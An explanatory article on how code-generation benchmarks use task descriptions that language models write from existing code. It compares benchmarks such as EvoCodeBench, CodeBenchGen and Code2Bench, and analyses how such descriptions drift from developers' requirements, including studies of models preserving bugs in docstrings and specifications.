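# Task descriptions written from code by language models: how code-generation benchmarks use them and how far they drift from developers' requirements

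## What a code-generation benchmark task contains

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well language models write code. Each task describes in text what the model should build. The model writes a program, and automated tests check whether it is correct. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 291 benchmarks for all kinds of software work, released before June 2025. Some teams built their benchmarks by hand, some collected tasks automatically, and some did both.

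A task description is the text that specifies what to build. In many recent benchmarks, a language model wrote it. The builders took a finished function (a named block of code that does one job) from a real project, had a language model (the writer model) describe it, and gave the description as a task to the other models being tested (the solver models). The writer model can only describe what the code does, and the developer may have needed something else. Drift is any difference in meaning between the task description and what the developer needed.

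### The parts of a task

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems whose structure became the usual format for later benchmarks. Models were scoring above 90% on it by 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

One of the easier problems in HumanEval is to write a function called `incr_list`. The solver model is given the signature, `def incr_list(l: list)`, which contains the function's name and its input. Below that is a docstring, the comment that Python programmers attach to a function to explain what it does, what it takes and what it returns. (The general term, for any programming language, is function comment.) The docstring here is "Return list with elements incremented by 1", plus two worked examples. The solver model has to write the rest of the function. It is not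 shown the benchmark's own one-line solution, called the reference code, or the tests, called hidden tests, of which HumanEval has 7.7 per problem on average.

Most functions in real projects don't stand alone like this, so benchmarks that draw on real projects also supply the surrounding code. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 projects and found that 73% of functions depended on code defined elsewhere in the same project. Its benchmark uses 1,874 functions from 117 Python projects. Each task has a signature, a description, reference code and tests, along with the rest of the project's files and a list of the other parts of the project that the reference code uses. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 17% of the tasks from signature and description alone, and 53% when it could also read the rest of the file. Both scores are long out of date, but the gap between them shows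 that a solver model gets much of its information from places other than the description.

The tests normally come from the project too. Li and colleagues kept a function only if the project had runnable tests for it that passed on the reference code and failed on wrong programs, which reduced 590,365 candidate functions to 3,764. To find the relevant tests for the benchmark REPOCOD, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, replaced the target function with a deliberate failure, reran every test in the project, and noted which ones went from passing to failing. Either way, the reference code passes the hidden tests by construction, so if the developer made a mistake that the tests miss or repeat, the benchmark counts the mistaken behaviour as correct.

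### From tests to a score

Earlier work often scored generated code by its textual similarity to the reference. Chen and colleagues objected that very many different programs can do the same job, and textual similarity doesn't show that they are equivalent. Liang and colleagues give two examples scored with CodeBLEU, a similarity measure. A generated line that matched the developer's except for a longer variable name scored 58, while generated code with a wrong number, which broke it, scored 77.

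With tests, a program passes or it doesn't. Models give different answers on different attempts, though, so researchers usually let the solver model try each task several times and report Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. If the model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, are all failures.

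Suppose a model generates n = 5 programs for a task and c = 2 of them pass. For k = 1, the fraction of selections containing only failures is 3/5, so Pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so Pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation of Pass@2, 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased and gives results that are too low on average. They generated 200 programs per problem, but other teams generate far fewer to save money.

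*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of tasks resolved instead of Pass@k. Its tasks require models to change an existing project rather than fill in one function. A task counts as resolved if the model's change applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass. At least one of those tests must have failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it.

Neither score accounts for the quality of the description. A solver model that fails the tests loses the same credit whether it misinterpreted a clear description or faithfully followed a misleading one.

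### Who writes the description

Some benchmarks use task descriptions written by people. Besides HumanEval, the main example is *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which has 100 tasks invented from scratch. Each asks for a whole class, which is a group of related functions that share data. DevEval recruited 13 developers to describe existing functions because it found that the original comments "often are vague". One developer drafted each description and another checked it. The instructions required each description to read naturally, as if a working developer had written it, and to clearly cover the code's purpose, inputs and outputs.

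Other benchmark builders reuse text that developers wrote for their own work. REPOCOD uses developers' docstrings unchanged. SWE-bench uses issues, which are the bug reports and feature requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. These average 195 words and describe a problem with the software that may involve several functions, so they are quite different from a comment on a single function.

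*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the developers' docstrings and adds a second version of each, written by 13 engineers. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the originals with one brief and one detailed version, written by six annotators, because the originals varied so much in style and some functions had no comment.

The remaining option is to have a language model read the code and write the description. Benchmarks do this to different extents. *FeatureBench* (2026) uses a model to fill in docstrings where the source code lacks adequate ones. *ComplexCodeEval* (2024) supplies automatically generated docstrings alongside the originals. A model writes every description in *EvoCodeBench* (2024), by Li, Li and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with DevEval's.

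### Why builders turned to language models

The simplest reason is that much real code has no comment worth using. The evidence comes from unrelated samples, but it points the same way:

- In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), 47% of 238 functions sampled from 12 Python projects had a docstring.
- In *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark built from whole repositories, 54.4% of functions have none and 27.5% have a single line. Only 10.9% have a detailed one covering inputs, outputs, examples and errors.
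- In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026), about 76% of 2.7 million functions lack comments. Solidity is a language for programs that run on blockchains, so this figure may not carry over to ordinary software.

Benchmark builders who use only developers' own comments as task descriptions have to discard most functions. Liang and colleagues kept only functions with more than ten lines of docstring, which gave them good descriptions but limited them to unusually well-documented code. They ended up with 980 tasks from 11 popular projects, almost a third of them from a single machine-learning library.

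Writing new descriptions by hand is slow. ClassEval took about 500 person-hours for its 100 tasks, and DevEval took about 674. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ClassEval's also covers writing the tests and solutions, while DevEval's covers writing the descriptions. DevEval's total averages a little over 20 minutes for each of its 1,874 published tasks, which does not seem prohibitive.

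Creating benchmark tasks is expensive because new ones are needed repeatedly. Language models train on public code, and a model that has already seen a task and its solution can pass from memory. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand in 2021 for this reason, but the problem persists. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the two reasons the company stopped reporting results on this widely used, human-checked subset of SWE-bench. On some tasks, every leading model that the company probed could reproduce the developers' fix, or details of the problem text, word for word. In one case GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from only a snippet of the task description.

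EvoCodeBench planned a new version about every six months, drawn from newly created projects. It uses a language model to write the task descriptions, citing the labor of writing them manually. The first version had 275 tasks, which would take around 100 hours to describe by hand at DevEval's pace, so at this size a model is more a convenience than a necessity. Manual writing would be hard to manage for a benchmark ten times larger or one refreshed monthly.

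Benchmark builders sometimes also reword old tasks to give models text they haven't seen. Yu and colleagues commissioned their second set of docstrings partly because models had probably seen the originals in training. New wording can only partly solve this problem, since the models may have seen the code as well.

### Requirements and comments

In software engineering, a requirement is something a user needs to solve a problem or reach a goal. It exists before the code does, whether or not anyone writes it down, and the code can violate it. A comment that someone writes afterwards by looking at the code is a description of that code, so if the two disagree, the comment is wrong.

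Suppose a shop wants to offer free shipping on orders of 100 euros or more, but the developer types `total > 100`, which leaves out orders of exactly 100. A language model reads the function and writes the comment "Returns True if the order total exceeds 100." The comment describes the code accurately but misstates the shop's requirement, and nobody could tell that from the comment alone.

A description can be accurate in two senses. It has fidelity to the code if it is true of the reference code, and fidelity to the requirement if it describes what the developer needed. The shipping comment has only fidelity to the code. The two kinds of fidelity are equivalent when the code does exactly what the developer needed, as is presumably the case for many simple functions. When the code does something else, a description that is true of it drifts from the requirement.

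Human authorship does not settle the matter. DevEval's papers and data call the descriptions "requirements", but the 13 developers wrote them from finished code that belonged to other people, which put them in much the same position as a writer model. What matters more is whether the text came before the code:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the description | Before or after the code |
|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, Du and colleagues | People working for the benchmark | Before |
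| SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues | Users and developers of the project | Before the fix |
| REPOCOD, Liang and colleagues | Developers of the project | Could be either |
| DevEval, Li and colleagues | People working for the benchmark | After |
| EvoCodeBench, Li and colleagues | A language model | After |

In ClassEval, participants wrote the description first and then the tests, and four people who had written neither then wrote the solution. In one task, a vending machine's `purchase_item` function must return False if the product is out of stock. If a solution returned something else, a reader could find the bug by comparing the code with the description. That check would fail if the description had been written from the faulty solution, because it would present the wrong return value as the intended one.

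Working developers start from requirements that look very little like any of these texts. For *From Requirements to Code*, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners at 14 companies between November 2024 and February 2025 about how they used language models to write code. Most worked from user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants. They found these too abstract to give to a model. One developer had tried pasting in a requirement for controlling a measuring instrument and never got usable code back.

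The developers broke the requirement down into programming tasks and then added design decisions about which libraries to use, what format the data should have, and how the new code should fit with the old. At one company, the product owner writes the user story and the developers then write a technical specification for it, covering points such as what to do with invalid input. A developer gives the model one of those points at a time, together with the existing code.

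Ullrich and colleagues recruited their interviewees through their own network, and models have improved much since then, so the complaint that a model cannot work from a user story may not hold up. The observation about what user stories leave out should stay true for longer, because someone or something still has to make those decisions. Ullrich and colleagues also object that researchers call almost any description of a program a requirement, including programming contest puzzles, and ask them to distinguish between generating code from natural language and generating code from requirements. By that standard, nearly all function-level benchmarks test only code generation from natural language.

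A function comment that spells out inputs and outputs is arguably closer to what these developers typed into a model than a raw user story would be, so benchmark builders can fairly claim that model-written descriptions have a realistic level of detail. But the developers reached that level by starting from a need and making choices along the way, whereas a model writing a description starts from the finished code. The code alone doesn't show which behaviour the user asked for, which the developer chose, and which is accidental.

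## How a language model turns existing code into a task description

EvoCodeBench has the easiest pipeline to follow because Li and colleagues published the exact prompt they gave GPT-4 to write the task descriptions. Later benchmarks use newer models and longer prompts, but most also start by finding code that tests can check, then have a model describe it.

An unrelated benchmark by Wentao Zhang, Jianfeng Wang and colleagues (2026) is also called *EvoCodeBench*. It uses puzzles from the practice site LeetCode with their original problem statements, so it has no descriptions written from code.

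### Choosing the functions

Li and colleagues began with open-source Python projects on GitHub that were less than six months old, had more than 50 stars (users' bookmarks) and came with their own tests. They set the age limit to avoid contamination. They extracted the functions from these projects and dropped trivial ones, such as empty functions. For each remaining function, they looked for project tests that called it, installed the software the project needed, and ran the tests. They dropped any function without tests that would run.

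A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, then split each function into its signature and its body and listed the other parts of the project that the body uses. The body became the reference code. The list is used to compute a second score, which measures how many of those parts a solver model's program also uses.

GPT-4 then wrote a description of each function. Given a separate prompt, it sorted the functions into ten subject areas, such as databases and multimedia. Li and colleagues then picked functions at random, aiming for a mix that resembled 500 real projects in how much the functions depend on other code. Two of the 25 projects supply 113 of the resulting 275 tasks, so the set is less varied than the number of projects suggests.

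### The prompt

The prompt opens with "Please write natural language comments for the given Python function." GPT-4 has to state what the function does, what each input is and what the function returns. It may also give data types and explain how the function uses each input. The prompt then gives one human-written example, a function with its description, followed by the function to describe. GPT-4 wrote one description per function with greedy decoding, meaning it always chose the most probable next piece of text.

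Although the prompt asks for comments, it labels the space for the answer "Requirement:", and the dataset keeps that label. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues explain that models' skill at generating code comments inspired this step. Comments normally help people understand existing code, but here a solver model uses them as instructions for what to build. They appear directly below the function's signature, where a docstring would usually go.

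Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the function and the example. Their prompt left out the function's tests and the rest of the project, which they had already collected, as well as issues, commit messages (developers' notes on what they changed) and callers (code elsewhere that uses the function). Leaving out the tests makes sense because a description based on them could reveal what they check. Issues may not have helped much, because projects this young have had little time to accumulate them.

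In one of the published descriptions, GPT-4 wrote that a function called `_cleanup_cache` removes cache directories "to prevent issues from corrupted files from previous runs" and then recreates them. The part about corrupted files is a reason, and program instructions don't usually contain reasons. GPT-4 may have found it in a comment inside the function or guessed it, and someone who reads only the description can't tell which.

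The same description doesn't identify the directories. When GPT-4, as the solver model, was given only the signature and description, it made up an attribute that was supposed to hold them. It wrote correct code when it was also given the part of the file above the function, where two functions return the right directories.

GPT-4 annotated all 275 functions in 69 minutes for $3.11. For comparison, Li and colleagues hired five developers to annotate the same functions, which took 23 hours and cost $172.50. The developers averaged about five minutes per function, compared with more than 20 in DevEval, where a second developer checked each description. The model still saves a lot of labor, but much less than one would estimate from DevEval's figures.

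### What other pipelines give the writer model

In *CodeBenchGen*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) wanted to use code from projects that have no tests. They took 4,079 Python functions from an existing collection and had GPT-4 rewrite each one to run on its own, for example by replacing a call to an online service with a fake connection. GPT-4 then wrote tests. If the code failed them, GPT-4 debugged the code, the tests or both, for up to three rounds. The number of examples that passed rose from 1,260 at first to 2,343 after three rounds, and further filtering left 1,931.

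GPT-4 wrote the task descriptions from the revised code after the repeated refinement, which therefore improved the code and tests but not the descriptions. A description can match the revised code and still misdescribe what the developer originally wrote. The collection already pairs each function with its developer's docstring, but Xie and colleagues used a model because they wanted descriptions that covered inputs and outputs. Earlier research had found that such descriptions help solver models.

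*CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o refine the developer's docstring where there was one. The prompts include the function's code and, for Python, some example inputs and outputs. They are much more demanding than EvoCodeBench's, and tell GPT-4o to pay attention to the order of the function's checks and to mention edge cases and "magic numbers" (unexplained constants in the code). One prompt gives the example of a function that adds a special string to the end of its result. The docstring should mention the string, because a solver model could not otherwise write the function correctly. The Python prompt for functions that use libraries also tells GPT-4o to leave out implementation details, and it isn't obvious which details it should mention and which it should leave out.

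Instructions like these make the task fairer to solver models, but they also tie the description to the code's behavior, even when that behavior is wrong. For example, the shipping function from the previous section mistakenly checks `total > 100`, and the developer's docstring might have correctly given the threshold as "100 euros or more". GPT-4o's instructions are to keep existing information if it is accurate and to make the docstring match the function's behavior, so it would probably change the correct docstring to match the faulty code. If it kept the correct statement, the task would become unfair, because the tests take their expected answers from the reference code.

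Builders can also withhold code from the writer model. *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (2024) introduced RepoClassBench, whose tasks ask for whole classes. GPT-4 wrote detailed descriptions after seeing the entire class except its import lines. It also wrote sketchy descriptions without seeing the bodies of the methods (the functions inside the class), so it could not describe how they work. The sketchy descriptions make the tasks harder. A writer model that can't see the method bodies can't copy the mistake in `total > 100`, but it also can't mention the 100 unless the number appears elsewhere in the class.

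*TeleSWEBench*, by Gajjar, Mamaghani and colleagues (2026), starts from commits, which are saved sets of changes that often affect several files. Its descriptions are therefore longer and broader than function comments. The commits come from srsRAN, an open-source software project for 5G networks. For each commit, a writer model receives the commit information and writes instructions at up to three levels of difficulty:

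- Easy instructions give the exact files and lines, the code to remove and the code to add.
- Medium instructions explain what should change and why, and name the affected files or areas, but don't give line-by-line edits.
- Difficult instructions give the overall goal and a few hints, without naming files or functions.

In one sample commit, the developers changed six files to replace a setting that had several named options with a true-or-false value. Even the difficult instruction for the solver model specifies this replacement, and a hint includes a suggested name for the new value. The instruction gives simplification as the aim but mostly describes the developers' solution.

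### How builders check the descriptions

| Benchmark | What the writer model sees | What it writes | Check on the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCodeBench, Li and colleagues | The function and one worked example | Purpose, inputs and return value | Developers compared it with a human-written one afterwards |
| CodeBenchGen, Xie and colleagues | Code that GPT-4 has already revised | Functionality, input and output | Students attempted 64 of the tasks afterwards |
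| Code2Bench, Zhang and colleagues | The function, any existing docstring and, for Python, example inputs and outputs | A docstring, or the Java equivalent | None comparable to the check on its tests |
| TeleSWEBench, Gajjar and colleagues | Commit information | Instructions at three levels of difficulty | A validator model must approve it with confidence of at least 0.9 |

TeleSWEBench is the only one of the four that checks every description before accepting it. A validator model receives the commit, the description and the intended difficulty, and checks whether the description is clear, realistic, consistent with the commit and suitably detailed. If it rejects the description, the pipeline tries again with a more capable writer model.

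For each commit, the pipeline starts with the difficult instruction and stops at the first level that fails. Gajjar and colleagues chose this order because they expected exact instructions to be harder to get right than vague ones. The results are consistent with that. The pipeline produced 313 difficult instructions, 279 medium ones and 142 easy ones, so only about half of the commits with an acceptable medium instruction also got an acceptable easy one. A filter of this kind may therefore let vague descriptions through more easily.

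The 0.9 threshold applies to the validator model's rating of its own confidence, not to a measured error rate. The validator can catch an instruction that contradicts the commit, but it has no more information about the developers' intentions than the writer model had, so it may well share the writer model's mistakes about why the developers made the change.

In the CodeBenchGen study, computer science graduate students solved 81% of the 64 tasks they attempted. Xie and colleagues take a solved task as a sign that its description and tests are consistent with the reference code. However, the students could see the test results after each attempt and revise their answers. They solved only 34% of the tasks on the first try, so much of the 81% may reflect what they learned from the tests.

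Code2Bench's strict checks apply to its tests rather than its descriptions. Each task has about 500 tests, which together must exercise every branch of the reference code, meaning each outcome of each decision in it. Code2Bench also translates its descriptions into another language and back to vary their wording. This back-translation is meant to reduce bias and does not test whether a description is right. A round-trip test would check that more directly, by having a model rebuild the code from the description and using tests to compare the result with the original, but none of these four pipelines includes one.

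### How common the practice is

The share of benchmarks that use model-written descriptions is hard to determine. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) describes the usual input in function-level benchmarks built from whole projects as a signature and, optionally, a docstring. This category includes docstrings written by developers and by models.

Some recent benchmarks use a model only to fill gaps. In *FeatureBench*, for example, a script combines the documentation with a fixed template to produce the task. Others keep what the developers wrote. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) gave solver models the original signatures and docstrings of 400 classes from real Python projects. *ReCUBE* does the same for whole files, removing the function bodies and import lines. Where a function has no docstring, the solver model has to work out what the function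 should do from the rest of the project.

Model-written descriptions can also stay in use long after newer models have replaced the model that wrote them. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (September 2026) used RepoClassBench's C# and Java tasks to test whether comments by Claude Opus 4.7 help other models write code. Those tasks still use the class descriptions from the 2024 benchmark.

### What each input reveals about intent

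A function's code shows what it does with each input. Its name and comments often make the general purpose clear, but they rarely show whether the developer intended a detail such as `total > 100`. A stronger model would describe the code more accurately, but it can't recover information the code doesn't contain.

Surrounding code can help the writer model describe a function. If the page that calls the shipping function displays "Free shipping from €100", a careful model could notice that this conflicts with the function's code. Callers also show which inputs occur in practice and which parts of the result the project relies on, which can help separate important behavior from accidental behavior. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* compares its method with a simple docstring prompt that includes both the function and its surrounding code.

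Tests written by developers can be even more informative. A test for an order of exactly 100 euros would show that someone had thought about that case, unless they copied the function's output into the test. In the benchmark BOBA-Bench, a model writes the task descriptions from tests. Example inputs and outputs produced by running the function are much less informative, since they only repeat what the code does.

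A commit shows what the developers changed. If it replaced `total > 100` with `total >= 100`, the boundary was clearly deliberate. But if the commit added the function, the changed lines contain little more than the function's code, and any explanation has to come from the commit message.

Issues and pull requests, where developers propose and discuss changes, provide the most direct evidence of intent. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) prompts a model to describe features using pull-request records and to consider the motivation for the change as well as the implementation. The descriptions serve as questions for testing software documentation, but a code-generation benchmark could use the same kind of input. This would work best where the developers had written down their reasons, because a model asked for a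 motivation that isn't recorded could invent one.

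## How a description written from code can miss what the developer needed

A single line of Python can be correct in one project and a bug in another. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `return sorted(list)`. Python sorts capital letters first, so this line puts "Zebra" before "apple", which is a bug if the developer wanted to ignore case. A writer model given only this line has no way to determine which order the developer wanted. It can write "Sorts the list", which fits both projects but doesn't mention case, or it can describe the case-sensitive order exactly, which misstates the requirement in the project that needed to ignore case.

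Giving the model a whole project doesn't remove the problem. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had models recover requirements and design documents for 1,000 projects from a map of each project's structure and files such as its README. They point out that the same code can fit more than one specification or intent. This limit also applies to function comments written from code, though they are much shorter than these documents. A model that graded the documents rated them clear and consistent, but less reliably correct.

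### An invented example

Take an invented function, `shorten`, that cuts long titles for display:

```python
def shorten(text, limit=80):
    if len(text) <= limit:
        return text
    return text[:limit].rstrip() + "..."
```

Suppose the developer needed titles that fit an 80-character column and didn't mind how the function showed that a title had been cut. The function's last line keeps the first 80 characters, removes any spaces at the end and adds three dots. A title of 100 characters with no spaces therefore comes out 83 characters long, too wide for the column, but nobody has noticed because most titles are short.

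### Kinds of drift

A description omits detail when it leaves open a choice that matters to the developer. For example, "Shortens text to the limit" leaves unclear whether the dots count toward the limit. Similarly, GPT-4's description of `_cleanup_cache` in EvoCodeBench omits which directories to clean.

Omissions are easy to miss, even for experts. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but an automated check showed that a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

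Descriptions written by people also leave out details. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, a model had to predict a function's outputs from its docstring. It got every answer in a test right 5.6 to 19 percentage points more often with docstrings designed to capture the code's full behavior than with ordinary docstrings, whether those were written by humans or models.

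A false statement is one that is untrue of the reference code. For example, a model might see `.rstrip()` and wrongly write that `shorten` "cuts the text at the last complete word". *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026), which is about converting programs through a written description, warns that unsupported assumptions in the description can give the new program behavior the old one never had. It also warns that a description loses detail if it is too abstract, and carries the old program's constructs into the new one if it is too close to the source.

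A description that follows the code too closely can also present an implementation detail as a requirement. For example, a comment that requires shortened titles to end in three dots rules out a program that uses the single character "…", which the developer would have accepted. If the titles also go to an old display that can't show that character, the three dots are a real compatibility requirement, but the code is the same either way.

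Models make this mistake in formal specifications too. In *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave models real GitHub issues and the relevant code, and had them write short programs to check whether functions behave correctly. One check depended on an internal variable that an equally good solution might not have. Another rejected legitimate results because its list of permitted data types was too short. Checks that were too strict, or that depended on internal details or one way of storing data, made up about 35% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's failures and 24% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

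Sometimes the writer model describes a bug as intended behavior. A comment to keep the first 80 characters and then add three dots turns the mistake in `shorten` into an instruction. If the bug is a missing step, the description may not mention the step. Vitale and colleagues show a real Java method whose developer's comment said that it empties a queue "and notifies the dataset change to the nearby devices". The code emptied the queue but didn't send the notification. A description written from that code could be accurate and still omit the required notification.

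Finally, a description can leave out the function's purpose, or a non-functional need such as speed, security or compatibility. Knowing the purpose helps a solver model handle cases that the description doesn't cover. For example, a solver that knows the title has to fit an 80-character column can work out that the dots count toward the limit.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give a security example in which a Java method inserted tooltip text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without neutralizing characters that a browser could treat as code. A model wrote in the method's docstring that the text "should be properly escaped" before it is passed in. This made the caller responsible for the missing step, whereas the developers fixed the method so that it did the escaping itself.

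### The W, D, T account

Three sets of programs make these differences more exact:

- W is the set of programs that the developer would accept.
- D is the set of programs that satisfy the description.
- T is the set of programs that pass the hidden tests.

These sets contain programs rather than inputs and outputs, so a program that gives the right answers can still be outside W if it is too slow.

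The reference code always passes the tests, because benchmark builders keep only tasks where it does. It also fits the description if the description is accurate, but nothing guarantees that it does what the developer needed.

Ideally, D and W would be the same set. This requires two properties, which Lahiri calls soundness and completeness for formal specifications. A description is sound if it accepts every acceptable program, so that W lies inside D, and complete if it rejects every unacceptable program, so that D lies inside W.

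| Kind of drift | In terms of the sets |
|---|---|
| Omitted detail | D includes programs outside W |
| False statement | The reference code is outside D |
| Implementation detail presented as a requirement | W includes programs outside D |
| Bug described as intended behavior | The reference code is in D but not in W, and D requires the bug, so D and W don't overlap |
| Lost purpose or non-functional need | D includes programs outside W, and these often pass the tests too |

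A description that makes a false statement about code the developer would accept is always unsound, because it rules out that code. But if the code is faulty, a statement that is false of it may describe exactly what the developer needed.

False statements are also the only kind of drift that a reader can find by comparing the description with the code alone. Finding the other kinds requires knowing W, which usually isn't written down in full anywhere. Lahiri makes the same point about formal specifications, arguing that only the user can ultimately settle whether one is correct.

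### Three comments on the same function

Suppose the hidden tests for `shorten` include a title of 100 unbroken characters. The benchmark's builders got the expected answer by running the reference code, so the test expects the 83-character output. The table shows what happens when a solver model follows each of three comments:

| Comment | Length of the solver's result | Fits the column? | Passes the test? |
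|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortens text to the limit." | Probably 80 or 83, depending on how the solver treats the dots | Only if 80 | Only if 83, with the same dots |
| "If text is longer than limit, returns its first limit characters without trailing spaces, followed by '...'." | 83 | No | Yes |
| "Shortens text so that the result never exceeds limit characters." | At most 80 | Yes | No |

The vague comment leaves the solver to guess. The literal comment makes the task fair, since a solver that follows it will pass, but the resulting program doesn't meet the developer's need. The third comment states the need correctly, and a solver that follows it fails. (It also omits a detail: a program that always returned an empty string would satisfy it.)

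Rewording the comment can't fix this task, because once a test expects 83 characters, no program is in both W and T, and a solver can't both meet the need and pass. A benchmark builder who picked the comment with the highest pass rate would pick the literal one. If none of the tests used a long title, solvers could pass with any of the three comments, and no one could detect the bug from the score.

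### Formal specifications misled by faulty code

Language models sometimes follow faulty code even when they can see the real requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* using formal specifications, which state in logical notation what must be true before and after a function runs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

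Wang and colleagues used 500 programming contest problems, with 500 correct and 903 incorrect solutions in C, all originally written by people. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro a problem statement and one solution, without saying whether it was correct, and asked for a specification. An incorrect solution should fail verification against a specification that is faithful to the problem statement.

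The three models made 2,709 attempts on incorrect solutions and produced 1,730 specifications in valid notation. Wang and colleagues classified these using the verifier's result and up to 40 test cases for each:

| Category | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the problem statement and fails verification | 676 | 39% |
| Wrong | Fails verification but doesn't match the problem statement | 368 | 21% |
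| Misled | Passes verification because it follows the faulty code | 111 | 6% |
| Weak | Passes because it is too loose to expose the fault | 74 | 4% |
| Other | The method could not classify it reliably | 501 | 29% |

A weak specification omits a detail, and a misled one describes a bug as intended behavior. Misled specifications were more common than weak ones for all three models.

The 6% figure probably understates the problem. A specification counts as misled only if the verifier can prove that the code meets it, and the verifier often fails to prove this even for correct code. It works best on the simplest programs, which have no branches or loops. For incorrect programs of this kind, 35 of the 210 valid specifications (one in six) were misled. For incorrect programs with nested loops, only 2 of 424 were, but the verifier approved just five specifications in that group. The classification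 is also rough, and agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 150.

Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the expected behavior from the problem statement alone, then write a specification and revise it over several rounds of feedback. The share of incorrect programs that received a correct specification rose from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, the rounds of feedback made the results slightly worse.

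These percentages don't apply to plain-language comments. A formal specification has to be provable, which may encourage models to stay close to the code. Contest problems are also more precise than most software requirements, and Wang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode.

The same mechanism probably applies to EvoCodeBench. The models in the study had the requirement and still sometimes described the faulty code instead. EvoCodeBench's writer model had only the code and one worked example, so it was much less likely to notice a bug. The study also shows why agreement between a description and its code is weak evidence of quality. The two can agree because both are right, because the description is too vague to conflict with the code, or because it describes the bug as intended behavior.

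### Faulty code described in plain language

Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about comments. They took 318 Java methods with known bugs from 17 open-source projects and had language models write docstrings from the faulty code. Two people then checked all the docstrings by two of the models:

| What the docstring does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the bug | 48 (15%) | 66 (21%) |
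| Describes the correct behavior | 198 (62%) | 151 (47%) |
| Neither | 72 (23%) | 101 (32%) |

Models can often recover the correct behavior from faulty code, most easily when the rest of the code makes the purpose clear. For instance, a method called `equals` was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but wrongly returned false if Java stored them as different types. A docstring written from the faulty version still led to a test that expected the correct answer.

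However, Zhao and colleagues prompted the models to look for mistakes and describe a corrected version. EvoCodeBench's prompt has no such instruction, and Code2Bench's requires the description to match the code's behavior, so these benchmarks' descriptions of faulty code would probably preserve more bugs. The bugs in Zhao and colleagues' study also come from a well-known public collection, so the models may have seen the fixes in training.

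Asking a model to infer the developer's intentions can lead it to add requirements that the code doesn't support. For the tooltip method, the more demanding prompt produced a docstring that correctly required escaping. But the docstring also specified an empty title for missing input, and neither the faulty method nor the fixed one checks for missing input.

When Zhao and colleagues had the models write tests from the docstrings without seeing the faulty code, docstrings that preserved a bug often led to tests that treated it as correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the 48 bug-preserving docstrings led to at least one such test, compared with 7% of the other 270. A solver model that writes code from a bug-preserving docstring could be misled in the same way.

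More capable models are not necessarily safer. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests directly from code. The models that found more bugs when shown correct code also tended to write more tests that counted buggy behavior as correct when shown faulty code (correlation 0.90). This is partly because some models write more tests overall, but the correlation was still 0.72 when measured by the share of tests.

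Vitale and colleagues tested whether comments help models fix bugs. They had GPT-3.5 write comments for Java methods, then trained small models to repair the faulty versions. One of these models reproduced the developers' exact fix for 2.8% of bugs without comments, 9.8% with comments written from the fixed code, and 2.7% with comments written from the faulty code. The models are old, but the comparison suggests that the benefit came from information in the fixed code, and that describing the faulty code added nothing useful about what the developer needed.

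A description of faulty code can still help someone who already knows the requirement. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in code written by two models and found that a plain-language account of the code would have made the fault recognizable in 156 of 191 cases for one model and 169 of 203 for the other. The developer who needed an 80-character title could see the problem by reading the literal comment on `shorten`, but a solver model that knows nothing about the column would treat that comment as an instruction.

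Checks based on code also tend to find different problems from checks based on a specification. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) compared the suspected bugs that each approach found and the other missed. Errors in logic, calculation or the handling of stored data made up 61% of those found only from specifications and 31% of those found only from code. For problems with malformed or out-of-range input, the shares were 16% and 49%. Code seems to be better for finding how a program might break than for finding whether it does what its users need.

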